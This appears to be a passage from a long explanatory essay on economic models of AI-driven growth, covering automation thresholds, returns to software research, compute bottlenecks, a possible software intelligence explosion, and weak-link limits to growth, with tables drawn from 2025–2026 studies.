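A penalty for duplicated research would leave the thresholds unchanged if it were the same in the past and the future. Between 1971 and 2014, each 1% increase in chip research came with about a 5% improvement in chips, and that figure already includes the effect of any duplication. If λ was 0.75 throughout, the same data imply a β_H of 0.15 instead of 0.2. Additional research effort then contributes less, but the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly, and the two changes cancel out.

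The duplication penalty matters if it becomes larger when AI does the research. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Chip research has taken about ten years to double, but in an explosion it would double much faster. Many copies of one AI system might also pursue the same approach more often than people with different training would. But Michael Kremer has considered a λ above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from having more colleagues. Economists have not agreed on a value for λ.

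The table shows the thresholds recalculated for each of these changes separately. The last column gives the total for the automation assumed in the simulation. Growth explodes only if this total is above 1.

| Assumption | Same share everywhere | Hardware research alone | Software research alone | Total in the simulated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' values | 13% | 20% | 100% | 1.33 |
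| Software as in the chess program | 14% | 20% | not possible | 1.15 |
| Software as in other programs | 13% | 20% | 77% | 1.63 |
| Chip research weighted by patents | 10% | 14% | 100% | 1.44 |
| Chip research at Intel alone | 20% | 39% | 100% | 1.21 |
| New parallel penalty, λ = 0.75 | 17% | 27% | not possible | 1.01 |
| New parallel penalty, λ = 0.5 | 23% | 40% | not possible | 0.69 |

The threshold for automation everywhere stays between 10% and 23%, so it doesn't depend on any single estimate. The simulated explosion is less robust. Adding a moderate new penalty for parallel work removes almost the whole margin, and also using the chess program's value for software lowers the total to 0.88.

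### What happens below the threshold

The same equations imply that growth would already be much faster before the economy crossed the threshold from ordinary to explosive growth. The table shows the long-run growth of output if machines do the same fixed share of the work in all four sectors, while the workforce and the number of researchers each grow by 1% a year. The figures are calculated from the model using Davidson and colleagues' values.

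| Automated share in every sector | Long-run growth of output, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| Above 13.3% | no steady rate; growth explodes |

For most purposes, the difference between 12% and 14% automation matters less than the difference between either and zero. Even steady growth of 14% a year doubles an economy's output about every five years. The long run may take decades to arrive, however, so an economy's growth figures could look normal for some time after it crosses the threshold.

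These calculations also hold the automated shares fixed. In reality, firms would automate more tasks as AI became cheaper and more capable, so an economy that is below the threshold with 5% automation today might cross it later. In their presentation, Davidson and colleagues list the pace of automation as another thing the model doesn't explain.

### The assumption that lets a small share count for so much

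An automated share of 20% can start an explosion only because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so more computation can always make up for a lack of people. Research effort in each sector is then human labour raised to the power 1−f, multiplied by AI labour raised to the power f, where f is the automated share of tasks. If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research and AI labour increases a millionfold, research effort rises 16-fold, even though the same number of people do the other 80% of the tasks.

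If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, the same millionfold increase raises research effort by only 25%, and adding more AI labour can't raise it further. The automated tasks become almost free, but researchers still have to run the experiments or approve the designs that machines can't handle. The loop then fades however low β is, and no fixed automated share below 100% makes growth explode.

Davidson and colleagues put bottlenecks first in their 2025 list of what the model leaves out. In the working paper, they argue that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. So when the elasticity is below one, how fast machines take over the remaining tasks matters more than whether automation has already passed 13% or 20%.

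## Can AI research speed itself up without the rest of the economy?

An AI laboratory can improve its software without buying new chips. If AI systems did that research, each improvement would let the same chips run more of them, or more capable ones, which would then find the next improvement. This loop could run far ahead of the rest of the economy, because nobody would have to build factories or power stations first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the accelerating version of this loop a software intelligence explosion in the research group Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By software they mean everything except the chips, including training methods, model design, data, and ways of getting better work out of a finished model, such as prompting.

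### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, are how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. In the earlier notation, r is λ/β_S, so it equals 1 if β_S is 1 and researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If AI does all the research, and research needs only thinking, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

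Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a laboratory that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

| How fast ideas get harder to find | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as hard each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
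| One and a half times as hard each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson think software now doubles about every six months. They think automating the research could cut this to a month or two, because the chips that train a leading AI model could soon run millions of copies of it. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the one before, and software in the growth model would reach infinity within three months.

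### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Most of the evidence comes from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who in 2024 compared the rate of improvement in several kinds of software with the growth in the number of researchers. The table adds two rougher figures. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson compared the typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The figure for language models is calculated from growth rates for OpenAI that Ho and Whitfill (2025) collected in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

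| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff grew 2.3-fold a year. Weighted by their shares of spending, these inputs together grew 3.2-fold a year, while the training efficiency of language models tripled each year, which puts r just below 1.

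None of these figures is reliable enough to show whether the true value of r is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that ideas spill over between fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on image recognition, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the effort behind those models. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. For output, researchers have only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they have to assume that the rate was constant.

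Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates by judgement. They think r could be up to twice as high because improvements in training combine with improvements in how people use the finished model, and up to twice as high again because new capabilities matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. That gives a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because chips became far more plentiful during the years the data cover and would not in this scenario. These adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so the conclusion depends more on them than on the data. A related Forethought simulation by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also holds computing constant. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

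Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses such numbers to estimate rough odds for three feedback loops: AI could improve software, AI could design better chips, and AI and robots could build more chips.

| Loop | Returns, r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, possibly higher | 50% | – |
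| Chip design | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The returns for chip design start from a historical value of about 5, in line with the β_H of 0.2 in the multi-sector condition. Chip production ranks highest because, once machines build machines, any improvement in them pushes r above 1. The odds apply only if AI has already automated all the relevant work, including physically building chip factories, and governments don't intervene. Forethought presents them as a rough note, and the 50% for software suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

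### Research also needs experiments

Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes computing power. A new training method is worth little until someone has tried it, and with a fixed stock of chips, a million automated researchers would have to share the computing power that a thousand people use for experiments now. Whether this stops AI research from speeding itself up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing power and thinking in AI research.

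In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for each case, assuming that an AI system can fully replace human researchers and that the computing power for experiments is fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Software progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times the share of research spending that goes to thinking is above 1 |
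| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The bottom condition is very hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find with each advance, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The middle condition is also hard to meet, since Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of research spending, which means r would have to be above 3. Once corrected for computing's share, all of their own estimates of r fall below 1.

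When σ is below 1, even unlimited thinking can speed up research only to a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a version of the model where σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. The ceiling depends heavily on σ and on computing's initial share of the budget, as this calculation from the same formula shows.

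| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if computing is half of spending | Ceiling if it is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, the bottleneck would hardly matter until AI had changed radically. With an elasticity of 0.5, which is typical of estimates for machines and workers in manufacturing, automating all the thinking in AI research would at most double its pace. But nobody has good reason to think AI laboratories resemble factories in this respect.

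### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI laboratories directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages.

They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing in raw calculations, and at −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

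A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose the price of a calculation falls by 90% relative to wages, the laboratory buys 100 times as many calculations per employee, and its largest models become 100 times as big. Measured in calculations, the laboratory used 100 times as much per employee when the price fell to a tenth, so σ is 2. But a full-size experiment now needs 100 times as many calculations, each at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

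The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Whitfill and Wu see merit in each. They have better data for the raw computing version, but accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The data are too weak to support either figure with much confidence. No laboratory publishes how much computing it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of what the laboratory used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate based on experiments, because it makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year. Only changes in the number of employees are left to identify σ, and that number includes sales and operations staff.

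### Ways around the shortage of computing

Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, neither limits the other, whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

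This reply fails if laboratories must experiment on models as large as their best ones. They would use the more efficient methods to train more capable models, and their experiments would grow too. In Whitfill and Wu's version with full-size experiments, efficiency gains cancel out for this reason. To avoid this, a laboratory would have to keep its test models at a fixed size and rely on the results holding for larger ones.

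There is some evidence that AI research could advance with less computing power. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties before training it, using experiments with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run once its result is clear. And they expect a move towards methods that need little computing, such as prompting.

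*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses less encouraging work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who found that new algorithms have mostly helped large models. The gains were about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. If better algorithms need more computing before they pay off, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of gains. But laboratories had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small models while they could keep buying chips. An AI system working with a fixed stock might look for different algorithms.

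Time is another constraint. A large training run takes months, and each new generation of AI researchers has to wait for one to finish. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. If efficiency rose 30-fold, a laboratory could train a model ten times as big in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Some discoveries also have to come one after another, however many researchers are available. Ho and Whitfill criticise the standard model for leaving this out and so implying that enough researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes.

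More copies of an AI system may also add little if the system is not very capable. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be of almost no use in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models separately how better technology reduces the computing power AI needs for research work and how it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model assumes that the tasks are gross complements and leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments.

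### How laboratories divide their spending

The labour share question also arises within the AI industry, where it concerns the share of spending that goes to people. In 2024, OpenAI's budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so pay made up 41% of the two combined. Ho and Whitfill also estimated that pay's share is about 25% when only research staff are counted and their shares in the company are included. In 2024, Ben Cottier and co-authors estimated that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing a model.

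Published figures conflict on how OpenAI uses its computing. According to the press report that Whitfill and Wu relied on, OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments used the other 90%. Both can be true only if most of what OpenAI recorded as training was experiments. In that case, laboratories already devote nearly all of their development computing to experiments, which would suggest that experiments are very valuable to them.

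Pay fell as a share of research spending in Whitfill and Wu's data, and both of their results come from that fall. It suggests easy substitution between computing and labour if computing is measured in calculations, which became cheaper, but a severe bottleneck if it is measured in full-size experiments, which became more expensive. Researchers can infer the elasticity of substitution from a falling labour share only if they know what the other input is and how its price has changed.

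The figures also leave out what laboratories spend on running AI systems that do research, which is the AI equivalent of a wage bill. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say what the share was. It must have started at 1% or less, and if it started far lower, it could still be small.

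### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their group includes Whitfill, Wu, Trammell and Halperin, so their study builds on the earlier models more than it tests them independently. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

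returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

They use a value of 1 for the returns to research, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Historically, doubling either the computing power used for training or the efficiency of the algorithms has added about 4.5 points.

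The acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which will then double efficiency again at least as quickly. That is about 15% more research effort per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15% to meet the condition.

The only figures for the actual gain come from asking staff. In Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, technical employees reported an average fourfold increase in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required a nearly twelvefold increase.

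The 9% figure is probably too high on average, but it could be too low for the latest models. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Research effort gained per point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, as Anthropic's staff reported | 9% |
| Gain of 1.4 to 2 times, as technical workers told the evaluation group METR | 2–4% |
| Fourfold gain for staff who account for a third of research inputs | 3% |
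| Fourfold gain, all of it in the last 8 of the 16 points | 17% |

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and faster programming doesn't speed up experiments, so the lower figures are more believable as averages. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because early chatbots barely helped researchers. The recent rate could therefore be above the threshold even if the average over 16 points is below it.

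The threshold is uncertain too. The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year dates from 2024, and a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all stages of development is ten times a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But if research inputs have also grown faster, as OpenAI's figure for coding suggests, the threshold would be higher than 7%. It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the data are poor and the calculation can't show how close the threshold is.

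Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Both figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they often fail at complex debugging.

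METR's experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, shows a limit more directly. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements for around $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. If AI agents mainly pick the easy improvements, running more of them will not replace human researchers. But the result comes from one task, and METR's chart shows a single run, so a better model might get much further.

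AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose two steps in training each take half the computing, and AI changes one so that it needs almost no computing but leaves the other unchanged. Training becomes about twice as efficient, and then the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI systems progress most on tasks where a computer can check the result quickly.

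Forecasts made before this evidence were cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those answers because full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration.

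### From the laboratory to the economy

A software explosion would reach the wider economy only if the new systems could do work that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. The explosion itself needs only the narrow ones. AI systems could become superhuman at shortening training runs, proving theorems and writing code, all of which a computer can check, while making slow progress at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract. To learn such jobs, they might also need data that they can get only by doing them.

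Progress in AI research could spread to other kinds of work. An AI system that was trying only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, and would then be useful almost everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they don't rule out a broad one.

A laboratory whose models improve can also raise more money from customers and investors, and buy more chips, without waiting for GDP to rise. The loop would then no longer depend on software alone, and a shortage of computing for experiments would matter less. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though investors still finance most of their spending. A laboratory might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling access to them. Ho and Whitfill warn that AI progress could then accelerate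 a good deal before most of the world noticed.

The effect on output could be modest at first, even if the systems were widely available. Suppose software improves 30-fold in a year on the same chips, and AI does 5% of the tasks in producing goods and services. Under Davidson and colleagues' production function, output would rise by 11% at first, and by about 19% once investment had caught up. If AI did half of the tasks, output would nearly triple before any additional investment.

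## Do the tasks that machines cannot do hold growth back?

In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth explodes once machines do 13% of the work everywhere, because doing more of one task can always make up for doing less of another. Many tasks can't be replaced this way. For example, an airline without pilots can't sell flights, even if its booking software is free.

Tasks like these are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, and economists call the scarce ones weak links. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of weak links is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

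### Why cheap tasks lose their influence

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When machines make one of several complementary tasks cheaper, that task's share of spending shrinks, as food's share did when food became abundant. The economy's growth rate is an average of the growth rates in each task, weighted by spending, so the tasks that improve fastest count for less and less.

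Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks in which productivity grows by 10% a year, half goes to tasks in which it grows by 1%, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5.

| Year | Share of spending on the fast-improving tasks | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 29% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% |

If the fast tasks improved by 20% a year instead, growth would start at 10.5% but fall to 1.2% after 50 years. The economy would be richer than in the table, but its growth would have slowed sooner. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

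Automation counteracts Baumol's cost disease by moving tasks from the group where productivity grows slowly to the group where it grows quickly. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that growth could still explode if AI took over every task in both production and research. If people still had to do some of the tasks, those tasks would eventually determine how fast the economy grows.

### Unlimited free software

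Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited overnight while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If s is the share of GDP that the economy spends on those tasks, then

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. The gain would come only once, because software can't get any cheaper than free.

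The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer.

| What becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| All work that people do now (two thirds) | +60% | 3 times | 27 times |
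| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 1, the gain is infinite in every row. The choice of elasticity therefore matters far more for large parts of the economy than for software.

Conversable Economist cites the 19% figure as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two. But the formula leaves out what the displaced office workers would do next. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3, even without more machines. Many of them would need years of training, so the gain would probably be between 19% and 48% for some time.

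Computers are the best historical example of how tasks that machines cannot do can hold growth back. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, however fast the computer inverts it.

### Estimates for the next decade

Some forecasts of AI's effect on productivity multiply the share of the economy that AI will affect by the percentage it will save there. By this method, saving 100% on 2% of GDP raises productivity by 2%, the same gain as from unlimited free software. If AI cut costs by 14% in tasks worth 5% of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade.

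Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu, in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. A gain of 0.7 points would require, for example, savings of 35% in a fifth of the economy.

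The two figures differ because they are based on different estimates of how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so applying it to harder tasks could exaggerate the gain. But a forecast based on today's tasks and savings leaves out anything AI learns to do later. Neither estimate is much help in judging whether growth could accelerate after the decade ends.

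### How much past growth depended on spreading automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same logic to study the past 70 years. The figures here come from the March 2026 version of their preliminary study. In their model, firms use either machines or people for each task. The economy needs a fixed list of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3.

A firm switches a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, a machine will do the task for about half the cost of a person 20 years after the switch.

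Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. In American private business, tasks were on average 33% automated in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

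Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Total factor productivity would have risen by about 12%, whereas it actually rose by about 140%. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, and their share of income would have dropped almost to zero.

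The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. All figures are minimums.

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3, the main case | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not given |

A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen. In the last row, the same method would guarantee a loss of only about 3%. The 87% figure therefore depends heavily on the AI model's estimate of how fast automation spread, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the queries to check that the answers are consistent.

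The estimate may be too high. Jones and Tonetti print in full the instructions they gave the AI model for the car industry, which limited it to tasks that already existed in 1950. Newer work, such as maintaining websites, would not count unless it fitted under an older task. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which keeps their economic model simple but makes it hard to see whether new human tasks have partly offset automation.

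The result has also changed between versions. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarised a February 2026 presentation in which automation accounted for about half of past growth. Automation probably contributed a large part, since sustained growth is difficult to explain otherwise when the elasticity is low, but the precise share is uncertain.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. In the model, ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy.

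The first simulation continues the historical pattern of American private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth.

In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040 and explodes around 2060. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 contain versions of both simulations in which growth rises slightly faster.

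The explosion in 2060 is better read as coming about 40 years after machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as computers have. The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so the date itself shouldn't be taken literally.

Both simulations have three variants, because past data can't show what will happen to the last few tasks. The labour share differs greatly between the variants.

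| What happens to the last tasks | Labour share in the long run | Growth if past patterns continue | Growth if everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | 0% | explodes eventually | explodes around 2060 |
| People's part shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | about 63% | rises very slowly | explodes around 2060 |
| People always do 3% of tasks | 100% | eventually falls to 0.5% | eventually falls to 0.5% |

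In the last row, machines make everything else so cheap that all income goes to people doing the remaining 3% of tasks. Growth then depends on how fast people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the middle row, growth can explode while workers keep most of the income. If past patterns continue, the three variants look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures over that period which one the economy was following.

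As in Davidson and colleagues' model, growth in the middle row explodes if an initial 1% increase in output leads to a further increase of more than 1%, here through research, automation and investment. The further increase is 0.95% in the first simulation and 2.06% in the second. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

further output = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%,

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth.

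With x at 1.7%, the formula gives almost exactly 1 at the study's elasticity (σ) of 0.3, and it passes 1 at a σ of 0.32. The first simulation is therefore very close to the border between steady and explosive growth, and nobody knows the elasticity precisely enough to say which side the real economy is on.

But crossing the border would change little for decades. Weak links delay the explosion even in the second simulation, which is far beyond the border. Output there becomes infinite after 40 years. It would take about 23 years in an economy with the same starting growth rate and strength of feedback but no weak links.

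### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues argue that, despite bottlenecks, machines could take over the remaining tasks fast enough for growth to explode. The formula above gives a simple measure of the speed required, because automation adds x/(1−σ) to annual growth once the automated tasks cost almost nothing.

If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, and the workers move to the other half and do those tasks equally well, output rises about 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. The increase is the same whether people's share of tasks falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

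| Annual growth from automation | Time for people's remaining tasks to halve, σ = 0.3 | The same, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 41 years | 72 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |

The top row, with σ at 0.3, matches Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the United States since 1950. If the share of tasks left to people keeps halving every 41 years, growth stays steady, however large the automated share becomes. Growth accelerates only if each halving takes less time than the one before.

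Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster of Jones's simulations. It also predicts that machines will overtake people by about 2030 at every task that growth needs. The post accepts that weak links exist, but argues that the elasticity stops mattering "once the weak links are no longer human labor".

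Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in the same proportion. A task that held back the whole economy would be extremely valuable to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it. Coey also doubts that the difficulty of research will stay the same, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. If β, which measures that difficulty, fell from 3 to 2, an initial 1% increase in output would lead to a further 1.4% in the first simulation, and growth would eventually explode.

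Two of his other suggestions would matter less than they appear to. He proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. Machines in the model can already fully replace people in any task they are good enough to do, so digital workers would change the result only if they could also do the tasks that remain. He also suggests that AI could help people with those tasks instead of replacing them. That would raise the rate at which people improve, perhaps from 0.5% a year to 2%, but it wouldn't make growth explode if some tasks always needed people.

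*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports Coey's point about where effort goes. In its model, machines improve at a task by collecting data as they do it. If tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks where data are scarce, because those tasks are holding back output. Machines then catch up at those tasks, and automation spreads fast enough for capital's share of income to rise despite the cost disease. But this assumes machines can learn every task from data at a reasonable cost, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

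### Work that growth can do without

Even if people keep some tasks forever, those tasks may not be bottlenecks to growth. Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck tasks from other tasks in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which considers an economy where computers could do all valuable work. By his definition, quoted in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the economy does ever more of the task, or when the value of doing a little more of it rises without limit.

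Generating electricity is probably a bottleneck, but professional tennis probably is not, because an economy could produce ever more medicine, housing and transport with the same number of matches. That could change if people wanted to spend a constant or growing share of their income on human performers.

Restrepo argues that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people still did some of it, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to automate it, however high that was. People might continue to do other work, but their share of income would fall towards zero. If he is right, people could not always do 3% of essential tasks, as they do in one of Jones and Tonetti's variants.

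The argument fails if a bottleneck cannot be automated at any price, or if computing power stops growing before automation becomes worthwhile. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* suggests that physical work could meet one of these conditions. Moravec's paradox is that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines, even though machines do well at chess and mathematics. The paradox is a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that any physical task is impossible to automate, since human bodies do all of them using modest energy.

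*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different last weak link, human checking of machines' work. It argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight would prevent a growth explosion. That could be true and output could still grow enormously. It would rise more than 60-fold at σ = 0.3 if people's share of tasks fell from 19% to 1%, the rest became almost free, and everyone could do the checking equally well.

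### Evidence on the two assumptions

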